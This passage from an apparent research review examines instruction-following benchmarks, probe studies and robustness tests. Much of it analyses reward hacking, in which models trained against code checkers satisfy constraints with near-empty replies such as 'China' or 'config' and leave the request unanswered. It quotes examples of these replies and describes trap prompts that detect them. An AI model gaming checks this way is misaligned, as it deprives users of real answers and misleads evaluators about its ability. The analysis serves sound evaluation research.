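The model's parameters were the same in both rows, but its IFBench score was 32.3 points higher with reasoning on. A model that can draft a response, count its words and revise it will satisfy many constraints that it would miss in a single attempt. With reasoning on, Nemotron satisfies most of the unfamiliar constraints, although its low IFBench score with reasoning off would suggest that it had learned only IFEval's. At least for models like this one, much of the original gap between the two benchmarks could therefore reflect the lack of a chance to draft and revise rather than a lack of general skill.

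Reinforcement learning may raise scores by teaching a model to plan and check its response, which would help with almost any checkable constraint. It may also teach separate techniques for particular constraints. Scores alone don't distinguish these possibilities, so some researchers have looked for evidence inside the models.

### Whether models have one general signal for compliance

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something about a model's behaviour from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. If a model handled all constraints through one mechanism, a probe trained to predict whether it follows some constraints should also work for others.

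In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes on activations at the first token to predict whether a response would satisfy its constraint. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.88 for new requests with familiar constraint types, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.56 for new constraint types. The result was similar with all 25 of IFEval's types.

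The probes had therefore found a direction in the activations that predicted compliance across many requests, but it was almost no use for predicting compliance with unfamiliar kinds of constraint. This fits the view that a model has separate skills for keywords, length and so on. It is weaker evidence about whether training carries over, because the model's abilities could carry over even if a probe doesn't.

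Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, extended this approach to nine tasks, including constraints that IFEval's checkers can't handle. The tasks ranged from writing a sentence with a set number of characters to writing a positive review or a formal text. For each of three small models, they trained specialist probes on single tasks and a general probe on all nine.

| Model | Average accuracy of specialist probes | Accuracy of general probe |
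|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The general probe did better than chance (0.5) but worse than the specialist probes on average. Specialist probes worked poorly on most other tasks, except for some related ones. Rocchetti and Ferrara then erased from the activations the information the general probe relied on. Most specialist probes lost little accuracy, so recognizing success at each task did not require whatever the tasks had in common.

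Rocchetti and Ferrara also found almost no signal before the models began their responses. Accuracy rose once the models started writing and peaked at the end, which suggests that they tracked constraints as they wrote rather than planning for them. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models follow instructions by coordinating many language skills, not by using a universal mechanism for checking constraints.

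This conclusion is tentative for the models that matter here. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and the experiments didn't compare models before and after training against checkers. Such training might create a shared mechanism. The probes may also have picked up features unrelated to instructions, since in the Qwen model the supposed signal for several tasks was stronger in open-ended text than in responses to those tasks.

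If the conclusion holds, Borsboom and colleagues' doubt about claim (2) becomes more serious, since no single attribute would cause success on every checkable constraint. Claim (2) could still be a useful summary of a model's behaviour. But results on bracket and emoji constraints would then be weak evidence about syllable constraints, so a developer would have to test each kind of constraint that matters.

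### When the audit test becomes a target

An audit test works only while developers aren't preparing for it. IFBench's constraints and checkers are public, and developers now have good reasons to want a high score. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that Artificial Analysis, a widely used source of independent AI rankings, assesses instruction following only by how well models satisfy IFBench's constraints.

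Scores have risen quickly. In November 2026, the top results on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page were 83.3% for Grok 4.3 and 82.9% for both Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3. Artificial Analysis runs each model five times on 294 prompts (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). With so few prompts, the standard error is still about 2 points, so the three models are effectively tied. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed IFBench from its main index because the test no longer separated the leading models well enough. IFEval is even closer to its ceiling. That same month, LLM Stats, which collects benchmark results, listed the open model Qwen3.5-27B at 95.0%.

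NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 on the kind of constraint that IFBench tests. *Rufus-Air* did the same and also measured IFBench scores during that training. Using a test this way helps guide development, and Lambert and colleagues had kept IFEval-OOD hidden to avoid that.

Drayson further trained Nemotron 3 Super on nine datasets, including 15,000 examples from the instruction-following data that NVIDIA had already used to train it. With reasoning on, its IFEval score stayed at 90.20 while its IFBench score rose from 69.7 to 73.8. That gain can't be attributed to instruction-following training alone, because the other eight datasets may have contributed.

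Researchers still use IFBench as an audit test. For example, *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) treats IFEval as "in-domain", because its constraint types overlap with the training set, and IFBench as "out-of-domain". These labels compare the benchmarks only with the training set used in that run. If the starting model had already been trained on constraints like IFBench's, IFBench would not test unseen constraints, even if the new training set contained none of them.

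A high IFBench score is weaker evidence for claim (2) in 2026 than it was in 2025, because preparation for the test is now another plausible explanation. This doesn't show that the scores above 80% are inflated. Better reasoning could account for much of the rise, as Nemotron's 32-point jump suggests, and training on hundreds of varied constraints may well give a model a broad skill. A new test would provide stronger evidence if it were given before developers had time to prepare for it.

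*LIFT*, published in October 2026 by researchers at AI21 Labs, offers such a test. Its 784 tasks ask a model to draft a document, usually from an outline, with constraints that apply to particular sections. One section might have to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The researchers found that training on IFTrain barely improved scores, while training on their own LIFT-Train set, which came from the same generator as the test, improved them greatly.

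This looks more like the persona data's effect on IFEval and IFEval-OOD than like the main gain on IFBench. However, claim (2) concerns only constraints that code can check, while LIFT's score also covers what each section must say, which is judged by a language model. IFTrain could have improved performance on the checkable constraints while leaving the overall score almost unchanged. Comparing results on LIFT's checkable constraints alone would test claim (2) more fairly, preferably before other developers start training on LIFT-Train, which is also public.

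## Whether scores survive rewording and small changes

A model may also fail on constraint types it has practised if a prompt's wording or numbers change. When researchers wrote nine variants of each IFEval prompt, even the best model they tested failed at least one of the ten versions for more than a fifth of the prompts. Claim (1) covers new prompts with IFEval's 25 constraint types, so it implies that such small changes should make little difference. How much the result counts against the claim depends on what causes the failures.

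### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, reliability means consistent results, while validity concerns what the results can be taken to show. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable but wrong. A model could likewise pass every version of a prompt by writing 400 words of comma-free filler that answers none of them, so consistency alone can't establish claim (3).

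Inconsistency can still count against a claim that a model understands an instruction. A pupil who gets 47 + 35 right and 48 + 35 wrong may not have learned to add. Someone who understands an instruction knows what counts as following it, whichever number or phrasing the prompt uses. If a trivial change makes a model fail, its earlier success may have come from something narrower than understanding, or partly from luck. The failure could also be a slip in execution, such as a miscount.

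In a pilot experiment on word counts, Dong and colleagues turned 48 IFEval prompts into templates and filled in every multiple of ten from 50 to 800 with each of "at least", "at most" and "around", producing 10,944 prompts. The results of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, varied greatly with the number. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make it fail many prompts it had passed, even though any response that meets the first limit also meets the second. Perhaps the model treats the limit as a target and sometimes overshoots.

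### Ten versions of each prompt

For IFEval++, Dong and colleagues took IFEval's 541 prompts, after correcting the flawed ones, and had a language model write nine variants of each, three of each kind:

- **Rephrasing** changes the wording but keeps the task and constraints.
- **Distractor addition** adds a compatible constraint, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The checkers still score only the original constraints.
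- **Reconfiguration** changes a constraint's values, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". If there are no values to change, as with a demand for JSON (a structured data format), it changes the task instead.

Their measure, reliable@k, is the share of cases in which a model passes all $k$ versions. With $p_{ij}=1$ if the response to version $j$ of case $i$ satisfies every scored constraint, $p_{ij}=0$ otherwise, and $N$ cases:

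$$\text{reliable@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{k}p_{ij}$$

Reliable@1 uses only the original prompts, so it equals ordinary IFEval accuracy.

Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models. GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop from IFEval to reliable@10, at 18.3% (from 95.9% to 78.4%). Qwen3-0.6B had the largest, at 61.8% (from 58.0% to 22.2%).

The ranking of open models also changed, with Gemma-3-27B rising from 17th on IFEval to 7th on reliable@10. But the models ranked second to eighth on reliable@10 all scored between 61.2% and 63.4%, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so Gemma's exact rank is uncertain. The change in score gaps is clearer, as some models led Gemma by up to 7 points on IFEval but by less than 2 on reliable@10.

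One faulty variant is enough to fail a whole case. If 1% of the generated variants were impossible to satisfy, about 9% of cases would contain at least one. Dong and colleagues therefore gave a language model the checker's code and had it screen every variant. The model caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, though accidental flaws may be harder to spot. GPT-5 failed 21.6% of cases, so at most that share can contain an impossible variant.

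### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Passing ten prompts is harder than passing one, even if none of the ten is unusual. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version, independently of the others, it would pass all ten in

$$0.959^{10}\approx 0.66$$

or 66% of cases. It actually managed 78.4%, because its failures cluster in certain cases. If it had always passed either all ten versions or none, its reliable@10 would have stayed at 95.9%.

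The same calculation predicts 0.4% for Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 22.2%. A model that passes fewer prompts to begin with is more likely to fail at least one of ten, so Qwen3-0.6B's larger relative drop is poor evidence that it is more sensitive to prompt changes than GPT-5.

However, beating the independence figure doesn't require much consistency, because some cases are easier than others and a model will pass all versions of an easy one. Repeating the same prompt ten times gives a better baseline. Dong and colleagues did this for four models, with random sampling so that the responses could differ:

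| Model | IFEval accuracy | Ten independent passes, calculated | Same prompt, all ten passed | Ten versions, all passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 44 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 27 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 20 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0 | 4 | 53.0 | 34.8 |

Repetition alone accounts for about a third of Llama's drop and just over half of each Qwen model's. The rest, 12 to 18 points, appears only when the prompts vary. This split is rough because the main IFEval++ runs always chose the most probable next token. Random sampling probably causes some extra failures, so varying the prompts probably matters more than the table suggests.

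Newer models can be steadier, at least on elementary tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related prompts. The best five passed 96% to 98% of single attempts, and on average they had an 85.8% chance of passing all 16 attempts in a group, four per prompt. If attempts were independent, a 97% pass rate would give about a 61% chance of passing all 16. Only 13 of the groups test constraints like IFEval's, and the exam includes only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed, so the results don't show how often models fail ordinary instructions.

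### Rewording compared with other changes

Dong and colleagues also report reliable@4 for each kind of change, using the original prompt and its three variants of that kind. A model must pass four prompts in every column, so these scores are easier to compare with one another:

| Model | IFEval accuracy | Rephrasing | Distractors | Reconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 |
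| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3 | 77.8 | 73.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 |

Rephrasing lowers scores least for all four models. If their IFEval scores depended mainly on memorising the exact prompts, rephrasing should have lowered them much more. In a smaller comparison, *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) similarly reports that rewriting IFEval's prompts to separate the task from the constraints lowered a model's average score only from 78.3 to 77.5. But *RAIN-Merging* (2026) reports a notable drop for a reasoning model when 600 paraphrases replaced 200 of IFEval's prompts.

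These results don't rule out the possibility that models score well because they have practised IFEval's constraint types. Training on thousands of varied prompts, as the Tülu 3 team did, teaches a model to recognise a word limit in many phrasings. Such a model would handle paraphrases even if it could follow only the 25 types.

The other two kinds of change may lower scores more because they make the task harder. A distractor gives the model another requirement to satisfy, even though the checkers don't test it. Reconfiguration can replace "at least" with "around", which was more difficult in the pilot. So a larger drop from either change is not clear evidence that a model misunderstood the original constraint.

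### When the wording does matter

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, found much larger effects from less usual phrasings. They gave models 100 short factual tasks, each to be answered in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The task, target and checker stayed the same, and only the sentence stating the constraint changed. The table shows the percentage of responses with the right number of words:

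| Wording | Average of nine models | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 54.9 | 80.7 | 58.3 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | 48.2 | 64.3 | 55.0 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | 36.7 | 35.7 | 56.7 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 33.8 | 83.0 | 42.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 lost 45 points when the number came at the end of an ordinary positive sentence but lost none with the awkward "avoid" version. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern. The models had to count the same number of words each time, so poor counting alone can't explain these differences.

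Ambiguity doesn't fully explain these score changes either. Five human annotators all agreed that "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" require the same thing. Across 11 models, compliance was about 12 points lower with the second. Wording also affected which of two models scored higher. With "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of the model pairs that had a clear order under both wordings swapped places.

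Another of their experiments required a keyword to appear exactly once. Changing the instruction from a positive wording to an "avoid" wording lowered average compliance across six models from 77.4% to 44.3%. Most failing responses omitted the word entirely, so some models may have misunderstood the instruction as a ban on the word, rather than understood it and failed to carry it out.

Dong and colleagues' finding that rephrasing lowers scores least therefore applies to the paraphrases a language model writes by default, not to every equivalent wording. Zhan and colleagues also chose an unusually strict constraint and turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning. Extra reasoning usually raised reliable@10 in Dong and colleagues' tests, so it might also reduce the effect of wording.

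The familiar wording "Answer using exactly N words" had the highest average in the table, as expected if models had been trained on similar templates. But Zhan and colleagues didn't compare models before and after targeted training, and this wording may be easier to follow because it is short and direct.

Prompt text unrelated to the constraints can also affect how well models follow them. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes a test that attached the same IFEval-type constraints to prompts with and without a persona for the model to adopt. The persona made models less reliable, mainly on constraints that compete with writing in character. A model's IFEval score may therefore overstate how well it would follow the same constraints while playing a role.

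### Changing the numbers used in training

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of targeted training. Pyatkin and colleagues came closer by varying the numbers in the constraints they used for IF-RLVR. They trained the same Tülu 3 model on the same constraint types in three ways and tested each version on IFEval:

| Values in training | Result on IFEval |
|---|---|
| No overlap with the test's values | consistently lowest |
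| Same range as the test | higher |
| A wider range that includes the test's | about as high as the same range, often higher |

For example, in the version with no overlap, the limit on the number of sentences was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. If the model had learned to apply any limit it was given, this change should have mattered little. The lower score suggests that part of the gain was specific to the values used in training.

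Another explanation is possible, at least for the sentence limit. Many ordinary responses have fewer than 20 sentences, so a limit of 20 to 40 would rarely constrain them, and GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when every response passes. The model may have done worse on short limits because its training gave it little practice in obeying limits at all. Training on values that differ from the test's but are equally demanding would help separate the two explanations.

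The good result with wider ranges is more encouraging for claim (1). Training on values beyond the test's range doesn't seem to lower test scores, and it prepares the model for more of the numbers users might choose.

### Training for consistency

Dong and colleagues also tried to make a model more consistent. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 312 steps on either Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, or 6,623 prompts of the same three kinds as IFEval++'s variants. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the responses to the second set, and they kept only prompts for which at least one of 16 attempts passed the checks. Training on the second set raised reliable@10 from 34.8% to more than 45%, while training on Alpaca lowered it slightly.

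Dong and colleagues conclude that consistency benefits more from targeted training on closely related examples than from the quantity of data. But they made the training prompts from the same IFEval prompts as the test, IFEval++, and removed only exact matches with it. On average, the training set had about 12 variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. This is closer to practising reworded test questions than to learning to follow instructions in general. A model could, for example, train on a request for a blog post about sleep of at least 400 words, then be tested on the same request in slightly different wording.

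The gain on IFEval++ is real, but it may not extend to prompts about other tasks. The comparison with Alpaca can't show whether it does, because the two training sets differ in their constraints and response sources as well as in their similarity to the test. A fairer comparison would apply the same three kinds of change to constraint prompts unrelated to IFEval, or reserve some of IFEval's 541 cases for testing and exclude all their variants from training.

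## Whether responses that pass the checks still answer the request

Models usually answer the request even though no checker tests for it, because most of their earlier training encourages helpful replies. Reinforcement learning against checkers can undo this, since leaving out the answer doesn't lower the reward and often makes the constraints easier to satisfy. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve its purpose.

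Yoon, Seo and colleagues give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. When an IFBench request required exactly five numbers in the response, the model replied `No. 0 1 2 3 4`, which passes. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how well the reply answered the request on a scale from 1 to 10, and their average rating was 2.00. Without the constraint, the model wrote a substantive explanation with an average rating of 9.33. It could clearly answer the request, and an explanation can easily contain five numbers.

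### Why leaving out the answer pays

Many constraints apply to every sentence or every word, so a longer response has more chances to fail. Suppose a model must end every sentence with an emoji and gets each sentence right 95% of the time, independently of the others. A 20-sentence answer passes with probability $0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$, and a two-sentence answer passes with probability $0.95^{2}\approx 0.90$. GRPO will therefore tend to favour the short responses in a group, whether or not they answer the request.

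Yoon and colleagues show this happening with that same constraint. They asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to explain relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The original model wrote eleven sentences. After IF-RLVR training, it wrote two, and the second said only that every sentence ends with an emoji.

Constraints that set a minimum tend to make responses longer, but the answer can still be missing. Pyatkin and colleagues print a response to a mathematics problem about the most profitable price for potted flowers. The constraints required at least 972 words, four keywords, a fifth word at least five times, and six highlighted passages. The model wrote the five required words in bold over and over and never mentioned a price.

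Probability theory gives a compact description of what the reward leaves out. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and a response $y$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\; p(c\mid y,x)\;p(y\mid x)$$

The first factor on the right is high when the response satisfies the constraints, and the second is high when the response is a likely reply to the request alone. Yoon and colleagues point out that the IF-RLVR reward uses the checkers' verdicts as a proxy for the first factor but has no proxy for the second.

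### Losses on ordinary requests

Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate their own models' responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts, showing it each request without the constraints. On both benchmarks, GPT-4.1 gave higher ratings to the model from before IF-RLVR, even though the trained model passed more checks.

The trained model also did worse on requests with no added constraints. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares a model's replies to ordinary requests with those of a reference model. IF-RLVR lowered the Tülu 3 8B model's score from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to other tests as slight, which fits the results for knowledge (MMLU fell from 68.7 to 66.4) and mathematics (GSM8K fell from 84.3 to 83.2) but not the AlpacaEval result. DPO had earlier raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 33.5, and IF-RLVR reversed more than half of that gain. Since the model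 kept most of its knowledge, the training seems mainly to have changed how it replies to people.

### Trap prompts

Ratings from a language model are an indirect sign of reward hacking. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, looked for the shortcuts themselves. They wrote trap prompts that invite a known shortcut, such as a request for a blog post title in double angular brackets, "like `<<title>>`". A program then checks whether the response copies the placeholder instead of supplying a title. They looked for four kinds of shortcut:

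- placeholders copied from the prompt, such as `[name]`
- lists with dummy entries
- trivial repetition to reach a required count, such as "p p p"
- section markers with no section behind them

With $T$ the set of trap prompts and $D_I$ the shortcut patterns for prompt $I$, the hack rate is the share of prompts that catch at least one pattern:

$$\text{hack rate}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{I\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the response to } I \text{ matches a pattern in } D_I\big]$$

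The trap prompts are not used in training, so a model is not rewarded for learning to avoid these particular patterns. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with only code-based checks as the reward, its hack rate peaked at 65.74%.

That figure is the peak of a training run, on prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of everyday responses would be hacked. It may also miss shortcuts that fit none of the patterns, but it doesn't depend on any judge's taste in answers.

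Guo and colleagues also trained a model without their "intent check", in which a second language model judges whether a response does what the user wanted. The model trained without this check scored 90.0% on IFEval but had a high hack rate. Their best model with the check, which has 32 billion parameters, scored 87.43%. A developer choosing between the two by IFEval score alone would pick the one that takes shortcuts.

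### OLMo 3 before and after reinforcement learning

OLMo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes versions from several stages of training. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of versions, with one version in each pair taken after DPO and the other after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version satisfied more of IFBench's constraints but gave lower-quality responses. This matters because people can download and use these models, whereas the models in most experiments exist only to test a method.

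The comparison can't show that the checkers caused the loss. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's report on the models, the reinforcement learning stage mixed instruction following with mathematics, code and general chat:

| Share of training prompts | Reasoning models | Ordinary chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints scored by checkers | 29% | 22% |
| General chat scored by a language model | 20% | 29% |
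| Mathematics and code | 51% | 49% |

Half of the prompts were mathematics and code, and training on those might also have made the models terser or less attentive to open-ended requests. The chat prompts should have countered this, since the reward for those replies included a language model's rating of their quality, but quality on IFBench still fell. The models may have learned to write good answers when a prompt has no added constraints and to concentrate on the constraints when it does. Testing that would require another training run on the same mixture without the constraint prompts.

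### Five controlled runs

Yoon and colleagues removed this uncertainty by running IF-RLVR on its own. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning before the response, and the DPO checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B. All five runs used the 95,373 constraint prompts that Pyatkin and colleagues had released. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of the responses to IFBench, and its ratings fell after training in every run.

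| | Before | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| **Average of five models** | | |
| Constraint satisfaction (%) | 26.98 | 44.93 |
| Response quality (1–10) | 4.51 | 2.96 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning** | | |
| Constraint satisfaction (%) | 22.22 | 41.44 |
| Response quality (1–10) | 3.98 | 2.16 |
| Log-likelihood given the request alone | −1.50 | −5.91 |
| Response length (tokens) | 485 | 152 |

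The log-likelihood row measures the factor that the reward leaves out, $p(y\mid x)$, averaged over tokens. A value of −1.50 means that the original model, shown only the request, would give a typical token of the response a probability of about 22%. At −5.91 the probability is about 0.3%, so the response hardly looks like a reply to the request. Some decline is natural, because a text in which no word appears more than twice is an unlikely reply to almost anything. The log-likelihood therefore supports the quality ratings but couldn't replace them.

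KL regularisation, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point. Guo and colleagues found that the hack rate stayed high even with this penalty. Yoon and colleagues tested seven penalty strengths on Qwen3-1.7B, starting from zero. The strongest kept response quality at its original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%. A strong penalty limits useful learning as well as shortcuts, so this result doesn't prove that the whole 19-point gain came from responses that stopped answering the request. But a developer can't get that gain and keep the model answering requests just by adjusting the penalty.

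### Answers of a few words

The researchers behind *LIFT* recorded how the change develops over a training run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain's constraints and gave it 200 held-out prompts every ten steps:

| Training step | Median length in words | High-scoring responses under 30 words |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 114 | not given |
| 180 | 28.5 | 28.5% |
| 390 | 18 | 38% |

The last column shows the share of all responses that had fewer than 30 words and earned at least 0.8 of the maximum reward. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 by step 180, but answers kept getting shorter for another 210 steps, so a developer who watched only the reward would not have noticed the change.

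A short response isn't necessarily a bad one, since some questions need only a number. The printed examples are harder to excuse:

| Request | Constraints | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–1912 revolution | no word more than four times | `China` | *LIFT* |
| Explain what a Python function does | no word more than five times | `config` | Yoon and colleagues |
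| Define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads | a list with `!?!?` in place of bullet points | the four terms, with no definitions | Yoon and colleagues |
| Give the sentiment of a restaurant review and explain it | capitals only, two parts in italics, few uses of "y" | `IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY` | Guo and colleagues |

In a separate run, the LIFT researchers trained the same model on similarly formatted prompts but with a reward that also covered content, and its answers did not collapse. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of prompts were on different topics, so the reward may not be the only reason.

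These very short responses also bear on claim (2), about checkable constraints in general. In Pyatkin and colleagues' main run, the biggest gain on unseen constraints was in IFBench's words group, which rose by 41 points. Yoon and colleagues also found the largest gain in satisfaction on word-level constraints, along with the largest loss of quality and a marked drop in length. A one-word reply can satisfy several such constraints. As the constraints are worded, `China` satisfies at least four: it repeats no word, it has no neighbouring words with the same first letter, its only word has a prime number of letters, and that word contains two consonants in a row. A model that has learned to write very little will therefore do better on many constraints it has never seen, without having gained any finer control over words. How much of the 41-point gain came from this is unknown, but scoring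 only the responses that also answer the request would give an estimate.

### What a perfect writer would lose

Some constraints make a good answer impossible. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of summarising a text in one sentence whose words begin with successive letters of the alphabet. Even a perfect writer would produce a worse summary under that rule, and a judge who saw the request without the rule would mark it down. So a fall in quality might result only from following the constraint.

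Three of IFBench's 58 constraint types have the model copy text instead of answering, so a fully correct response deserves the lowest rating for quality. If these types make up about 5% of the prompts, they account for little of the 1.55-point fall in average quality in the controlled runs. Even a fall from 10 to 1 on every one of those prompts would lower the average by less than half a point.

The loss of quality that comes from following constraints could explain more of the results for leading commercial and open models. Yoon and colleagues gave several of them IFBench's requests with and without the constraints. All of the models did well on the requests alone and worse with the constraints, and those with the highest constraint satisfaction lost the most. The high scorers were therefore not simply bad at answering. But the same pattern would appear if every model were a perfect writer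 that sometimes ignored constraints, because answers would get worse only when a model followed them, and the models that did so most often would lose the most. Comparing the models only on prompts that all of them passed would show whether the high scorers still lose more quality when every model has followed the constraints.

The controlled runs allow a stricter test. Suppose quality fell only because the trained models obeyed constraints they used to break. Constraint satisfaction rose by 18 percentage points, so to lower the overall average by 1.55 points, each newly obeyed prompt would have to lose

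$$\frac{1.55}{0.18}\approx 8.6 \text{ points}$$

on a scale with only nine points between top and bottom. The measured loss on prompts that went from failing to passing was 2.05.

Prompts whose responses passed both before and after training provide even stronger evidence. Quality on these prompts fell by 1.26 points on average, and the constraints can't have forced the loss, because the original model had already satisfied them while giving better answers. One of these prompts asked for an explanation of a Python function. The original model explained it in three sentences without using any word more than five times and received a 7, while the trained model answered `config` and received a 1.

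The published averages also say something about the responses that failed their checks after training. Let $a$ be the share of prompts passed both times and $b$ the share newly passed. Together they make up 0.449 of all prompts, and $a$ can't exceed the original pass rate of 0.270. The average loss on the remaining prompts is then roughly

$$d=\frac{1.55-1.26a-2.05b}{1-a-b}$$

which lies between 1.1 and 1.5 points whatever the exact split. On more than half of the prompts, then, the trained models gave worse answers and didn't satisfy the constraints either. No price of obedience can account for that, except perhaps where a response met one of two constraints.

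### Constraints as a distraction

A third possibility, besides unavoidable trade-offs and reward hacking, is that constraints may distract a model even when they require nothing new. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, using problems in mathematics, question answering and code, where responses can be marked right or wrong without rating their quality. They took problems that a model had solved, described five features of its correct solution (such as its length, method and keywords), and added these to the prompt as constraints. Repeating the original solution would have met every constraint and still been correct.

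Every model lost some accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of its problems on average, but GPT-4.1 mini solved only 50.8% of its coding problems, although it satisfied 90.9% of IFEval's constraints. In a test that required solutions to mathematics problems to include between 1 and 16 keywords, eight models satisfied more than 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems.

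Part of this loss is unrelated to the constraints. When Qi and colleagues only reworded the mathematics problems to match the length of the constrained versions, six models solved between 92.6% and 97.9% of them, rather than 100%. Adding the constraints lowered those scores by a further 3 to 8 points. Some of the remaining failures were correct solutions in the wrong output format.

The effect is still real, and it complicates the DeepSeek example. A strong model might answer poorly under a constraint because the constraint draws its attention away from the task, not because it was trained to neglect the answer. Qi and colleagues found some support for this in the models' attention weights, which determine how much each part of the prompt influences the next token. The models put more weight on the constraints in failed solutions than in successful ones, especially towards the end. This is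 a correlation, though, and a model might also put more weight on the constraints because its solution is already failing.

In the controlled runs, the same model answered the same prompts before and after training. Distraction therefore can't explain the fall in quality, unless training made the model more distractible, which would be much the same problem. Otherwise, the fall must come from what the model learned from the reward.

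### Whether the judges just prefer longer answers

Language model judges may favour long responses, and the instructions here make this more likely because they list "depth" among the criteria and ask whether the response covers the topic thoroughly. Pyatkin et al. and Yoon et al. used essentially the same instructions, so their results share this weakness. If IF-RLVR only made responses more concise, such a judge might rate the responses as worse even though a busy user would prefer them.

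The judge evidently doesn't reward length as such. In one side experiment, Yoon and colleagues added a bonus for responses that were likely given the request alone, and Qwen3-1.7B learned to increase the bonus by repeating itself. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, while its rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Pattern matching on the trap prompts also detected shortcuts without any judge. And `China` alone is not a good chapter of a history, even for a reader who prefers short responses.

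A milder bias toward longer responses could still exaggerate the losses in less extreme cases. For example, judges might rate a sound 150-token answer below a 485-token answer that is no better. Comparing responses of similar length, or rating them without the criterion of depth, could show how much of the 1.55-point fall remains.

Ratings by people would be better still, particularly if the raters saw the constraints as well as the request and could judge which sacrifices the constraints required. The controlled runs also only include models of up to 8 billion parameters. For larger models, the evidence comes from comparing finished products, and their developers rarely publish enough about training to show how the checkers affected the results.

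## Whether gains appear on broader tests of instruction following

The falls in quality after IF-RLVR were measured on IFBench, which includes many constraints that few users would set. Tests with more varied instructions give limited support to the idea that practising such constraints makes a model better at ordinary instructions. Across five small models, IF-RLVR usually improved the format of responses but made them worse in word use, meaning and usefulness. However, one of the five improved on two of the three broader tests.

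### Separating an ability from the method of testing it

Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly with each other (convergent evidence) than with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant evidence). In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out that scores can also correlate because the tests share a method. For example, people who tend to tick "agree" may score high on two questionnaires even if one is about anxiety and the other about ambition.

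Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods each and putting all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The matrix below uses invented correlations across a set of models. The two traits are compliance with format instructions and compliance with content instructions. The two methods are code and a language model acting as judge. Code can check content only crudely, for example by searching for a required name.

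| | Format, code | Content, code | Format, judge | Content, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format, code | (0.95) | | | |
| Content, code | 0.55 | (0.90) | | |
| Format, judge | **0.75** | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Content, judge | 0.25 | **0.65** | 0.50 | (0.85) |

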